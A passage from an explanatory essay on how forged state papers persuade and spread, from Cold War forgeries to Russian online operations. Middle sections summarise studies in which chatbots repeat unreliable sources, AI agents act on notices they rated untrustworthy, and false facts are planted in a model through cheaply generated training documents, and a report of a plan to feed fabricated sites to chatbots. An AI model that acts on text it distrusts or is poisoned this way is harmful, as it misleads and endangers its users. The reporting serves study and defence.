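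The samples may also have been small. Richey reports a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of the information and their ratings of the decision, with a p-value of 0.003 (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two ratings were unrelated). If she copied both figures correctly, they imply about 50 participants.

Dick Heuer, a commenter on Richey's post, thought nobody had shown that the preference for classified information was a mistake. To call it a bias, he argued, you would have to show that the unclassified information was more likely to be right. He has a point about real secrets. Governments spend a great deal on finding things out and hide some of the results because they are valuable, so a classified report might well deserve more trust than a newspaper story about the same event. But a forger can easily type "SECRET" at the top of a page. In the experiments,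 the researchers vouched that the information had once been classified and since declassified, whereas the only evidence that a forged leak is secret is the document itself. Readers who have good reason to trust real secrets more can therefore be misled by a fake one.

Professionals have the same preference. National Intelligence University (2023), which teaches US intelligence staff, describes a strong preference in American agencies for classified over open sources, "at times to the detriment of accuracy and information sharing". A classified label may also overcome political distrust. In The Dish's summary of the research, *Our Secret Bias* (2013), the researchers suggest that the effect was visible after the first WikiLeaks disclosures, when people who normally doubted American officials believed those officials' private papers without question. This is an unmeasured impression of the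 public mood.

Officials also use the prestige of secrets. Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, argues that merely referring to intelligence makes a political message more credible. One of his cases is Colin Powell's presentation to the UN Security Council in February 2003 on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The presentation was authentic, but its content was wrong. Even a hint of inside knowledge may be enough. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that statements by unnamed officials can raise public support for using force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

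### How much a cue can do

At least one finding about surface cues has failed to replicate. In an early experiment, adding a trivial chart to a text about a drug made people believe more strongly that the drug worked, supposedly because charts look scientific. When the visualisation researchers Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen tried several times to replicate this, the text with the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. If anything, the chart seemed to help people understand the numbers slightly better.

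The chart findings don't directly test letterheads, seals or classification markings, but they do suggest caution about any cue whose effect rests on one team's small experiments. The secrecy heuristic is closer to that description than the formality effect, for which Linos and colleagues sent more than 65,000 letters and counted what people did. I am much more confident that formal letters get more replies than I am in the exact half-point effect reported for secrecy.

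A reader's existing beliefs probably matter more than either. *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports on work by Victoria Parker and colleagues on how people respond when they hear that information has been censored. Responses divided along political lines on subjects such as the risks of vaccines. A leak has a similar appeal because it offers something the authorities wanted to hide. It should attract readers who already suspect those authorities and may put off those who don't.

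Bayes's rule shows how a cue and a prior belief combine. In an invented example, two people see a leaked memo about a government cover-up, and both think its "secret" stamp is 1.5 times as likely to appear on a genuine memo as on a fake. One has long suspected a cover-up and starts at odds of 2 to 1 that the memo is genuine. The other thinks the idea absurd and starts at 1 to 20. The stamp raises the first person's probability from 67 to 75 per cent and the second's from 5 to 7 per cent, so they still disagree widely. In this example, the forger would gain far more by choosing a subject the audience is ready to believe than by perfecting the stamp.

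None of these experiments showed participants a forged official document. Travers and colleagues used genuine papers, and Linos and colleagues used genuine letters. Ranade and colleagues tested cybersecurity professionals with fakes, but these were plain text with no letterhead or seal. Later experiments on AI-written propaganda measured whether readers came to agree with a claim, which they can do without believing that a ministry made it.

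To test whether a seal or marking makes people worse at spotting forgeries, an experiment would need to show genuine and forged documents with and without it, and count both the forgeries people accept and the genuine documents they reject. If a seal led people to accept 20 more forgeries in every hundred and 20 more genuine documents in every hundred, it would have made them more trusting but no worse at telling the two apart. If they accepted 20 more forgeries but only 5 more genuine documents, they would have become worse at telling them apart. Most research on cues reports only whether belief increased.

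### Leaving the page

Readers can judge a document better by checking what other sources say about the organisation behind it than by studying the document itself. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched professional fact-checkers, academic historians and Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. One task was to compare the site of a large, established association of children's doctors with the equally professional site of a small breakaway group with a very similar name. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and closely read its content, layout, references and logo, and many misjudged the breakaway group. The fact-checkers left the page almost at once to search for the organisation's name in new tabs and read what others had written about it. They reached better conclusions in less time.

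Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading. Their study of websites was small, and fact-checkers do this for a living, so it can't show how much ordinary readers would gain from copying them. The historians' result is still striking, because historians work with documents and know how to question a source. Their close reading failed because the people who made the page controlled everything the historians were examining.

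A forger chooses a letter's crest, wording and signature, but usually can't control what appears on the ministry's website or what a satirist posted the day before. That is why Malashenko's search for earlier copies of the Burnham letter discredited it more than inspecting the letterhead could have.

How much a reader can learn by looking beyond the document itself depends on what sort of document it is. Suppose that a ministry puts 95 of every 100 genuine public notices on its website, and that only one forgery in 100 somehow gets there too. If a reader searches the site for a notice and doesn't find it, that is strong evidence of forgery, because a forged notice is about 20 times as likely to be missing as a genuine one (99% against 5%). But if the document is a supposed leak, its absence is no evidence, because a genuine leaked memo wouldn't be on the website either. The reader can still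 check who published it, whether the people it names held those jobs, and whether anyone independent has confirmed it, but these checks take longer and are often inconclusive.

Searching for confirmation can also mislead readers. According to Metzger and Flanagin, people trust information they find in several places, so ten websites that have copied one forgery can look like ten separate confirmations. A fact-checker asks where each copy came from. Many people now ask a chatbot instead of searching, and whether they are misled then depends on how the chatbot evaluates sources.

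### Chatbots and bad sources

A chatbot that searches the web adds the pages it finds to its context, the text it works from when it writes an answer. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined how well models handle unreliable pages in their context. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various sources. These ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and *The New York Times* to the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling pages with no named author. Each document had a matching web address. Because the subjects were invented, a model could not know the answers from its training.

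In the simplest task, a model received a factual question, 15 irrelevant pages and one untrustworthy source that contained the answer. It was told to ignore untrustworthy sources and to decline to answer if it was not confident. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o repeated the source's answer in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 37 per cent of cases when the source was 4chan and 71 per cent when it was fan fiction.

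Another task added a reliable source that contradicted the bad one. When 4chan was paired with *Britannica*, *The New York Times* or Wikipedia, o3 got only 1 to 3 per cent of the answers wrong. The models had evidently learned which sources deserve more trust, and Ahdritz and Kleiman note that all of them could say so when asked. But they mostly failed to use that knowledge when they had no better source.

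In a third task, models had to write a factual summary based on one good and one bad source. o3 included material from the bad source in 41 to 87 per cent of summaries, depending on the pair of sources. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the fan fiction.

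In the task with contradictory sources, Ahdritz and Kleiman counted "I don't know" as an error. When they repeated the task with real news articles to which they had added an invented detail, such as the colour of somebody's shirt, Gemini's error rate was 24 per cent. But it declined to answer in 22 per cent of cases, so it gave a wrong answer in only about 2 per cent. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and those trained to reason step by step mostly did better than the others, so current models may do better still.

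The single-source task is the worrying one for forged documents because there may be nothing to contradict a forged memo in the first hours after it appears, before the ministry has replied or a newspaper has checked it. The models in the test also had a warning that a forger would not provide, since a page from a fan fiction site was labelled as such, while a forged memo carries a ministry's name.

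### Distrusting a notice and acting on it

Chatbots increasingly act on what they read by filling in forms, sending messages or making payments. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices from fictional organisations, each paired with a legitimate notice from the same organisation. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for passwords or money and looked much like familiar scams. The other 117 were about schedules, places or procedures. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to follow it, along with simulated tools for doing so.

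The models often rated a notice as untrustworthy and acted on it anyway. Of the notices they had scored 3 or lower, Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 27 per cent, three small open-weight models on between 63 and 73 per cent, and Qwen3-14B on 99 per cent. Four of the five models were more likely to act on notices they had rated higher.

Adding recognisable signs of a scam to the notices didn't help much either. When Kanaan and colleagues did this to 395 notices, the average rating fell by nearly a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The user's instruction had far more influence. When the user forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to deal with it appropriately, instead of asking for the action outright, harmful actions fell to 54 per cent of their previous level. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less likely to act in general.

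Gemini refused every request for passwords or money. It acted on 48 per cent of the false notices about schedules and procedures, although it gave them an average rating of only 1.70. Perhaps it treated a change of venue as harmless even if false. However, the models could not check some of these notices with the information they had, and the user had asked for the action. Kanaan and colleagues also counted an action as harmful even if the model added a warning, though a human assistant might also send the message and say that it looked odd.

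When the models were not first asked for a rating, their harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, so tests that ask first probably make the models look safer than they are in ordinary use. A plain warning about misinformation reduced Gemini's harmful actions from 29 to 7 per cent, but it also reduced legitimate ones from 89 to 48 per cent. Training worked better for one small Llama model. After learning from 249 false notices with refusals and 249 genuine ones with correct actions, it still completed 97 per cent of legitimate requests and carried out 27 per cent of real archived attacks, compared with 97 per cent for a version trained only on genuine notices. Without the rating step, however, the model trained on both kinds of notice acted on 71 per cent of the attacks.

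### Facts learned in training

Models also absorb claims during training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used training to plant false facts in a model. For each fact, they generated about 40,000 documents that presented it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training, the model used the false temperature when writing software for an oven and often defended it in an argument.

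They then rewrote the documents to test whether the apparent source mattered. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. These changes made no difference to how firmly the model held the false fact. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, possibly because the rewritten documents were also more generic. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly helped most. Correcting obvious signs of fakery, such as placeholders in place of names, mattered much less.

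Planting a false fact worked better the more likely the original model had rated it, while absurd claims about the laws of physics often failed to hold up when someone challenged them. This is somewhat similar to how some human readers give more weight to what they already believe than to the letterhead.

### Why all three results can be true

The researchers measured something different in each of the three studies, though the results seem to disagree. Models can rank sources in the SMeL Test, ignore their own low ratings in the tests with notices, and learn equally well from famous institutions and from unidentified sources.

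A model asked to judge a source draws on what it has learned about sources. A request for a fact or an action does not prompt it to do this, and the text in front of it contains a ready answer. When two sources contradict each other, the model has to choose between them, so it uses its ranking of sources again. This would explain how o3 could repeat 99 per cent of 4chan's answers in one task and almost none in the other, and why asking for a rating first made the models somewhat safer.

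Training works differently. A model learns to predict text by reducing a quantity called the loss, which for a document of *n* words or pieces of words is

loss = −[log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 given word 1) + … + log p(word *n* given all the earlier words)]

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Truth does not appear in this formula, and neither does the author's reputation. A model could still learn to discount a kind of source if the rest of its training text kept contradicting that source. Earlier work that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that models do learn to favour reliable-looking sources when the training text contains such a pattern. In their own experiments the planted documents all agreed, whatever names they carried, so there was no pattern to learn.

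The planted documents also made up half of the final training mixture, a far larger share than anyone could reach in a big model's training data by posting pages on the open web. The experiment therefore shows what makes planting more or less effective, but it provides little evidence of how easily an outsider could do it.

### Project 2026

Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin-linked disinformation. The files describe "Project 2026", a programme to build imitation encyclopaedias, think tanks and media outlets that would rank high in search results and feed material to AI systems. Proposals included a Wikipedia-style site for Armenia with pro-Kremlin versions of heavily read pages, and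 hundreds of thousands of web pages aimed at Germany.

The plan fits the experiments well. A chatbot that searches the web and finds two conflicting accounts is likely to choose the one that looks like an encyclopaedia. If it finds only one account, it may repeat it whatever it looks like. In training, many varied pages that all tell the same story should have more effect than a famous name. Slocum and colleagues paid only about $80 to generate the 40,000 documents for one false fact, or $16 with a smaller model. The imitation sites would probably do best on obscure subjects, where no good source contradicts them, rather than on the war in Ukraine, where they would have to compete with the world's press.

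The files were themselves leaked, and Euromaidan Press does not explain how Bloomberg authenticated them. If genuine, they are the plans of a contractor that had reason to look effective to its clients. The agency set itself targets for traffic and engagement and tracked how its stories spread across platforms, but the article gives no figure for how often chatbots repeated them.

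## How forged state papers reach the public

Once a forged document is finished, the forger has to get people to see it somewhere that doesn't reveal who made it. The Social Design Agency tried to do this with imitation encyclopaedias. A forged cabinet minute does little harm on an account with no followers, and it is hardly convincing on the website of a hostile government.

A forger usually reaches a large audience in four steps. The forger picks a claim that people are ready to believe, plants the paper somewhere, launders it, and gets a trusted newspaper, politician or government office to repeat it. Laundering means passing a forgery through intermediaries to hide its first source and make a more trusted one appear to vouch for it. Some forgers skip steps, and sometimes other people get a trusted source to repeat the forgery for their own reasons.

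### A claim people are ready to believe

On 4 March 1959 the Hungarian news agency MTI sent its European outlets the text of a document supposedly signed by Sir Roy Welensky, prime minister of Rhodesia and Nyasaland. It said that African nationalist prisoners would go to a camp where those who refused to give up nationalism would die. MTI added that guards would throw them into wells of poisoned water. The forger may have drawn on real news. On 3 March, guards at Hola, the Kenyan camp that MTI named, had beaten eleven detainees to death, and the colonial authorities at first blamed the drinking water. But Alma Fryxell, who wrote the CIA's internal study of Soviet-bloc forgeries, thought the plan "perhaps too heinous" and found no sign that other media used the story that year.

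Readers had to believe much less to accept the Zinoviev letter. It is dated 15 September 1924 and carries the name of Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Communist International, or Comintern, the Soviet body for promoting revolution abroad. The writer tells the British Communist Party to get sympathisers in the Labour Party to press for new treaties with Moscow, to step up agitation in the armed forces and to prepare for revolution. The Spectator's *Did the notorious Zinoviev letter ever exist?* (2018), a review of a book by the historian Gill Bennett, describes the letter as very similar to Zinoviev's authenticated correspondence.

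The letter also can't have seemed far-fetched to British readers, who had heard similar things for weeks and would expect a professional revolutionary to call for revolution. Ramsay MacDonald's government, the first Labour government, had negotiated the treaties, one of which guaranteed a loan to the Soviet Union, and had dropped the prosecution of a communist editor. The historian and Conservative peer Lord Lexden writes in *Red scare* that on 10 October the *Daily Mail* claimed six cabinet ministers had accepted Russian jewels hidden in chocolates.

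Forgers sometimes spread a rumour before they produce the document that supports it. In March 1957 a rumour went round official circles in Paris that the French and Israeli general staffs were planning a new attack on Egypt. Fryxell reports that every version anyone could trace came from the director of a small weekly, who was notorious as a pro-Soviet propagandist. In April, intelligence reports from Lebanon and Italy contained much the same story. In October the Bombay weekly *Blitz*, which the CIA considered Soviet-controlled, announced that one of its correspondents had seen a secret Israeli war plan, and a month later it published the plan in a 78-page booklet. A diplomat who had heard the rumour in Paris might well have taken the booklet as proof.

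A violent event can prepare an audience much faster. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. Papers supposedly leaked from India's foreign intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing, then circulated online and appeared to show that India had staged the attack. People who already suspected this had a reason to share the papers and few ways to check them. Indian authorities called them fake, but the denial proves little because a government might also deny a real leak. Still, an anonymous leak comes with no record of who has held the documents, so those who say it is genuine have to prove it. Nobody has established who made these papers or whether they used AI.

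### Planting the paper

Fryxell counted 32 cases of forgery from 1957 to the middle of 1959, 25 of which belonged to nine connected series. In 18 cases, the forgers produced a facsimile. In the others, somebody quoted a supposed text or merely said that a document existed. Richard Helms, then a senior CIA official and later the agency's director, testified on the subject before a Senate subcommittee in *Communist forgeries* (1961).

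Later American publications were more selective. The US State Department reproduced ten forgeries in its 1983 paper. Gilbert Robinson, then acting head of the government's information agency, offered its overseas posts ten case studies in *Soviet Forgeries Field Manual*. All of these collections include only forgeries that American officials had detected, so they can't show how many forgeries the Soviet bloc made or how often those forgeries worked.

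The bloc's own media published many of the forgeries in Fryxell's study, but the forgers planted more of them in small, nominally independent newspapers that they subsidised or controlled, especially in poorer countries. In Burma, according to Fryxell, Moscow sent a Russian text to KGB officers at the embassy in Rangoon, who translated it into English and gave it to a newspaper. The newspaper translated it into Burmese. The officers then checked the printed version against the Russian and reported any differences to Moscow. A language model could do both translations in seconds, but the KGB would still have needed the newspaper to publish the text.

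Some forgers send a document to one official instead of releasing it to the public. By the summer of 1957, a parcel bomb had killed the wife of Strasbourg's police chief, and French officials had been receiving hate letters from a German nationalist organisation that demanded the return of Alsace-Lorraine. East Germany's intelligence service had invented the organisation. On 5 July the service posted a forged letter to a senior French official in West Germany, in which an American diplomat in Bonn advised Washington to support German ultranationalists. No newspaper printed the letter. Fryxell thought it was convincing enough that it could have damaged relations between France and the United States if the East Germans had not typed it on the same machine as some of their other propaganda.

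Manning, in *Document Forgery*, calls this a silent forgery and thinks it can be the most damaging kind, because the victim does not know there is anything to deny. Silent forgeries are also the most likely to be left out of a count.

### The manual at the embassy

Field Manual 30-31B went to both private and public readers, and people still argue about whether it is real. The US Army published Field Manual 30-31, on intelligence work in support of friendly governments, and a classified Supplement A. The disputed Supplement B is dated 1970, is marked top secret and has General William Westmoreland's signature. It describes a plan to stage violent attacks and blame them on the left to give a government an excuse to act. The American government accepts the manual and Supplement A as genuine but calls Supplement B a forgery.

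A Turkish newspaper published a translation of the forged US Army Field Manual 30-31B in 1975. The next year, someone claiming to be in the American armed forces left a copy at the Philippine embassy in Bangkok, with a covering letter to President Ferdinand Marcos. Newspapers and magazines in Spain, Italy and France then covered it.

The US embassy in Rome tried to stop the Italian magazine *L'Europeo* from printing the manual by writing to its publisher that publication would be "inopportune". He printed the manual together with the embassy's letter. The embassy then said that the manual was a fake, but in 1979 an American magazine critical of the CIA used the letter as evidence that it was real, asking why a senior diplomat would call the publication of a forgery inopportune.

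CIA officials told a congressional subcommittee in 1980 that Supplement B was a Soviet forgery, and the political scientist Thomas Rid reached the same conclusion in a 2020 book. But Licio Gelli, who ran a secret Masonic lodge with ties to the Italian far right, said the CIA had given it to him. Ray Cline, a former deputy director at the CIA, said in the 1990s that he suspected it was authentic. A Belgian parliamentary inquiry could not decide whether it was authentic or forged.

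Forgery seems more likely to me. Gelli had reasons to advertise American friends, and Cline offered a suspicion without saying he had ever seen the manual in use. Those who think the manual is real also point out that NATO countries kept secret networks in Western Europe, which became public in 1990. That makes the content somewhat more believable, but a forger could have written about a real policy, or guessed at one, without having a real manual.

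### Passing it on

On 28 September 1957 the Indian newspaper *Blitz* published two cables in which the American ambassador to Indonesia supposedly discussed arming rebels and overthrowing President Sukarno. Radio Moscow broadcast the story to Britain the following February. In April a Jakarta weekly, which Fryxell also lists as controlled, announced that somebody had confirmed the cables were authentic, and China's state news agency sent that report to Europe. European readers could now learn that an Indonesian newspaper stood behind the Indian one's story, but neither newspaper was independent of the governments that benefited, and nor was the Chinese agency.

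One forgery can also make another seem genuine. According to a separate CIA list, a forged memorandum attributed to John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, first appeared in an East German newspaper article about another forgery, a letter supposedly from Nelson Rockefeller.

Helms opened his Senate testimony with a case of laundering, retold in *The Power of Disinformation* (Holland, 2001), that involved a false news story rather than a forged document. On 22 April 1961 four French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle. One of them had served at NATO headquarters and was unusually pro-American. The next day *Paese Sera*, a left-wing newspaper in Rome, suggested that Washington had been consulted about the coup. *Pravda* repeated the story a day later, citing *Paese Sera*, and other Soviet-bloc and then Western outlets followed. Eventually *Le Monde*, the most respected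 newspaper in France, wrote in an editorial that it now seemed established that American agents had more or less encouraged the general who had served at NATO.

Helms explained that if the story had started in Moscow, "everybody would pinpoint it", so the people who planted it put it in Rome and quoted it from there. He was defending an agency that had botched the Bay of Pigs invasion only weeks earlier, which gave him a motive to blame Soviet propaganda for hostile stories. But the order of publication is easy to check, and *Le Monde*'s readers could not tell from the leading article how little evidence the story had started with.

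People wrote the Zinoviev letter and these Cold War forgeries without computers. Those who made and spread them depended on control of newspapers, which took years and money to acquire. The internet seemed to remove that need, since anyone could now publish a forgery on hundreds of sites without owning any of them.

### Six years with hardly any readers

A Russian operation that researchers call Secondary Infektion tried to spread forged documents online from January 2014 to early 2020. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) at the network analysis company Graphika found at least 2,500 posts, about one a day, in seven languages on more than 300 platforms. They also found more than 250 suspected forgeries, including letters, emails, tweets and petitions. They had good evidence that somebody in Russia ran the operation but could not say which organisation.

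To keep their work secret, the operators typically opened an account, posted one article and abandoned the account within an hour. One account on a German-language forum lasted seven minutes. Changing accounts so often made it hard for investigators to connect the forgeries, but it also meant that every article came from an account with no followers. Many Reddit groups automatically rejected posts from such new accounts, but the operators kept posting to them.

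The forgers were also careless with names. In one letter, Spain's foreign minister supposedly warned of a plot by extreme opponents of Brexit to assassinate Boris Johnson, but the forgers misspelled the minister's name below the text. They attributed another letter to "Jan-Olof Lindt", head of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, whose real surname was Lind.

AI probably did not write these papers. The texts in languages other than Russian contained mistakes that a native speaker would not make, but Nimmo and colleagues judged them too fluent for the machine translation of the time. The security company Recorded Future found edited screenshots and pictures of forged documents, but no evidence of deepfakes. The accounts also lacked followers, a problem that better English would not have solved.

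None of the forgeries gained significant traction, which does not mean that they had no chance at all. Suppose that each of 250 forgeries had the same chance *p* of reaching a large audience, independently of the others. The probability that every one of them failed would be

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

This is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.2 per cent, so a success rate of up to roughly one in 80 would still be compatible with every attempt failing. The real uncertainty is greater, because the same people made the same mistakes each time and moderators had probably deleted some posts before anyone counted them. The figure also applies only to this way of distributing forgeries, and a forger with a newspaper willing to print them could do much better.

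The operators sometimes tried to disguise the source of their stories. They posted an invented interview, in which a British intelligence officer described interfering in the American election, on BuzzFeed's unmoderated forum, where anyone could publish a page whose address began with buzzfeed.com. Then they published French and German articles that attributed the story to BuzzFeed itself.

In June 2015 a group that wrote under invented names used a forged letter from the US aid agency to accuse America of recruiting for Islamic State. The group published the article under the name Steven Laack. Three days later a Russian news site linked to the Internet Research Agency, the best-known Russian troll farm, reported the accusation and credited "American blogger Steven Laack".

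A few forgeries did spread beyond the accounts that planted them. One was a letter in which the speaker of Ukraine's parliament supposedly asked an American ambassador to help President Petro Poroshenko win the Nobel Peace Prize. The British conspiracy theorist David Icke shared the story, and a writer on a Canadian conspiracy website treated the letter as genuine. The Russian state outlet Sputnik then reported it in English, Italian and Turkish, but only the English and Turkish reports mentioned that the Ukrainian government had called the letter a fake. Nimmo and colleagues could not tell whether any of these outlets knew where the letter came from. Most of the outlets were already hostile to Ukraine or the West, so the letter probably reached few people whose minds it could change.

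The Social Design Agency appears to have found a better way to get an audience. In June 2025 a video made to look like a report from the broadcaster Al Arabiya claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* (2026) describes a leaked report in which the agency claims that 19 "project contractors" shared the story abroad and got more than 10 million views, and that foreign bloggers with millions of followers also distributed it. Nobody has verified these numbers, but one post by a former British parliamentary candidate shows about 2 million views, probably more than Secondary Infektion got from most of its forgeries combined. People could spread a picture of a forged memo in the same way. RFE/RL does not say whether anyone used AI to make the video.

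### False lines in real papers

An altered leak attracts an audience because of the genuine material around it. On 7 October 2016, David Satter, an American journalist whom Russia had banned from the country, typed his password into a fake Google page. On 22 October, CyberBerkut, which describes itself as a pro-Russian hacktivist group, published some of the documents from his email. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, obtained the originals from Satter. *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton et al., 2017) compares them with the published versions.

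Several of the documents showed no sign of tampering. The exception was Satter's report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the American government. He had listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty. In the published version, the forgers added ten more, nearly all of them real articles from other outlets, and most about corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin. They repeatedly inserted the work of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. They also cut references to Radio Liberty and a note about a translator, and changed dates and totals to fit the longer list.

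As a result, one station's reporting looked like a secret American programme that paid journalists and activists across Russia. Anyone who looked up the added articles would have found almost all of them, but the forgers had invented the connection between them.

Unlike the other articles on the list, one was supposedly due to appear after CyberBerkut released the list, on 24 or 25 October in *Vedomosti*, a Russian business newspaper. Hulcoop and colleagues thought the forgers might have had access to surveillance of the reporter. But the researchers found no such article later, so the forgers may have made it up or guessed wrong.

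In November 2015, CyberBerkut had also published altered versions of papers stolen from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by George Soros. Another website, DC Leaks, later published the unaltered versions, and the magazine *Foreign Policy* noticed the differences. Hulcoop and colleagues confirmed the differences using originals from the foundations, which help to fund Citizen Lab.

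| Stolen document | What the forgers added | Slip they left |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A row showing a grant to Navalny's anti-corruption foundation | A sum of money in the column for the approval date |
| Funding strategy | Navalny's foundation and, later in the text, three Russian media outlets | "An" left in front of "news sites" |
| Paper on Russia's law on non-governmental organisations | Navalny's foundation, with money arriving through the payment service Yandex | None reported |

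These slips look like the work of people editing by hand and in a hurry. The alterations also date from 2015 and 2016, before language models could have been much help. Today a forger could use a language model to make the same change consistently in thousands of stolen files. Hulcoop and colleagues found many links to known Russian hacking operations but no conclusive evidence that a particular government agency was responsible.

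State media quickly laundered the forgery in the Satter case. The news agency RIA Novosti and Sputnik's radio service reported CyberBerkut's release and quoted people who said the CIA was trying to start a revolution in Russia. RIA Novosti mentioned more than 20 reports intended to discredit Putin, a number that could only have come from the altered list, since Satter's original had 14.

In the Munk School's *New Citizen Lab report reveals cyber espionage disinformation campaign with Russian connections*, John Scott-Railton described the method as planting "fakes in a forest of facts". The method is especially hard on a third party such as Navalny, who had no original to publish because the documents were not stolen from him. He could disprove the alteration only if Satter or the foundations were willing to show their private papers.

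### Getting somebody trusted to repeat it

Secondary Infektion had its one real success with documents that were apparently genuine. In October 2019 its operators posted papers from trade talks between Britain and the United States on Reddit and two other sites, with the line "Great Britain is standing on her knees". They also tagged British politicians and journalists on Twitter. The papers seem to have attracted little attention until somebody emailed them to activists and to the Labour Party. Jeremy Corbyn, Labour's leader, then presented them in public shortly before the December general election, and news outlets covered them widely.

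This was the only time the operators are known to have used genuine papers, and the documents also travelled by a new route, so it is hard to say whether their authenticity or the route made the difference. Corbyn's staff might have caught a forgery, but the genuine papers did no better than the forgeries while they were only on obscure websites. Their authenticity probably mattered most once a politician had to decide whether to stake his reputation on them.

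The Zinoviev letter reached London through Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, now often called MI6, whose Riga station sent an English text on 2 October 1924. FCDO Historians' *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*, the official history, dates its arrival to 8 October, while The Spectator gives 9 October. On the 8th, MacDonald lost a vote of confidence in Parliament, which led to an election on 29 October. The intelligence service passed the letter to the Foreign Office, and copies went round Whitehall and the senior ranks of the armed forces, giving many people who disliked the government something that could hurt it.

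Conservative Central Office, the party's headquarters, obtained a copy, and so did the *Daily Mail*. Nobody has proved who supplied the copies. Donald im Thurn, a former MI5 officer, wrote in his diary that he told Central Office about the letter and that the party's treasurer promised him £10,000, but he had no copy to hand over. Lexden suspects Joseph Ball, then a serving MI5 officer and later the party's director of publicity, though he admits that there is no documentary evidence against Ball.

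On 24 October the Foreign Office sent the Soviet embassy a protest in MacDonald's name. MacDonald was away and had not signed it. Two hours later officials gave the protest and the letter to the press. The *Mail*, which sold nearly two million copies a day, led with "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters" the next morning. Its editor had shared his copy of the letter with other newspapers so they could all carry the story. The *Mail* noted under the headline that the Foreign Office had issued the document.

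That protest probably made the letter more believable than anything a forger could have written in it. Governments don't normally protest about letters they think are forged, so readers could take the protest as official confirmation that the letter was genuine. Officials had believed the letter at first and soon began to doubt it in private, but they were slow to say so. The election was held five days after the protest. Zinoviev denied writing the letter and the Soviet representative in London called it "an impudent forgery", but they would have denied it even if it were genuine. A ministerial committee investigated after the election and could not decide whether the letter was forged.

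Nobody has ever produced an original of the letter. Voters had an English text, and according to the annexes of the official history, a Russian version did not appear until 12 December. Bennett, then the Foreign Office's chief historian, investigated the case in the late 1990s with access to British and some Russian archives. Lexden quotes her as concluding that the letter was unlikely to be genuine. She thought that Ivan Pokrovsky, a Russian opponent of the Bolsheviks, may well have forged it, and that British intelligence officers in Riga knew about the forgery and possibly helped.

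One of Bennett's main reasons for doubting that Zinoviev sent the letter, given in a 2019 article, is that Soviet ministers seem to have had no idea at first what the British protest was about. She found no evidence that the British intelligence services or the Foreign Office conspired as institutions, but in Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* she does not rule out that individual officials took part. She has no doubt that right-wing interests leaked the letter to damage Labour.

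It is much less clear that the letter changed the result. The Conservatives won 412 seats. Labour lost 40 and kept 151, but gained about a million votes. Bennett believes the Conservatives would have won anyway because they had reunited after splitting over free trade the year before, and MacDonald did not blame the letter for his defeat. Lexden thinks it pushed nervous Liberals towards the Conservatives, which could also be true, since the Liberals lost 118 seats. There were no opinion polls, so nobody can separate the effect of the letter from that of the Soviet loan, the dropped prosecution and three weeks of hostile headlines.

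French officials handled a leak very differently in 2017. Shortly before the second round of the presidential election, someone published files stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The campaign said almost immediately that some were fake, and the electoral authority advised the media not to pass them on. Hulcoop and colleagues think this made journalists less eager to report what they found. Macron's staff later said they had probably planted some of the fakes themselves to waste the hackers' time. The warning seems to have worked, but it also discouraged journalists from reporting any genuine papers in the release.

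A government office can make a forgery look genuine by publishing files that contain it. In December 2025, the US Justice Department was releasing its records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as a new law required. The records included a forged handwritten letter from Epstein to Larry Nassar, the gymnastics doctor imprisoned for abusing his patients. It contained an insinuation about the president. The letter was on the department's own website, so the usual advice to check the official source would have made it look more credible.

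The department soon announced that the FBI had confirmed the letter was fake. The handwriting was not Epstein's, the return address lacked the inmate number that prisoners' mail needs, and the postmark was from northern Virginia, three days after he had died in a New York jail. There is no reason to suspect AI, because somebody wrote the letter by hand and posted it in August 2019, before image models could produce anything like it. Publication showed only that the letter was in the department's files, but many readers assumed that Epstein had written it. The department had to remind them that releasing a document does not make its claims true.

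## Forged orders, notices and court papers sent to get someone to act

Hardly anyone read the Secondary Infektion forgeries, but a forged court order can succeed with a single reader, who might be a lawyer at a phone company or a pensioner on a video call. Public attention would probably ruin the attempt, because somebody would ask the court whether the order was real.

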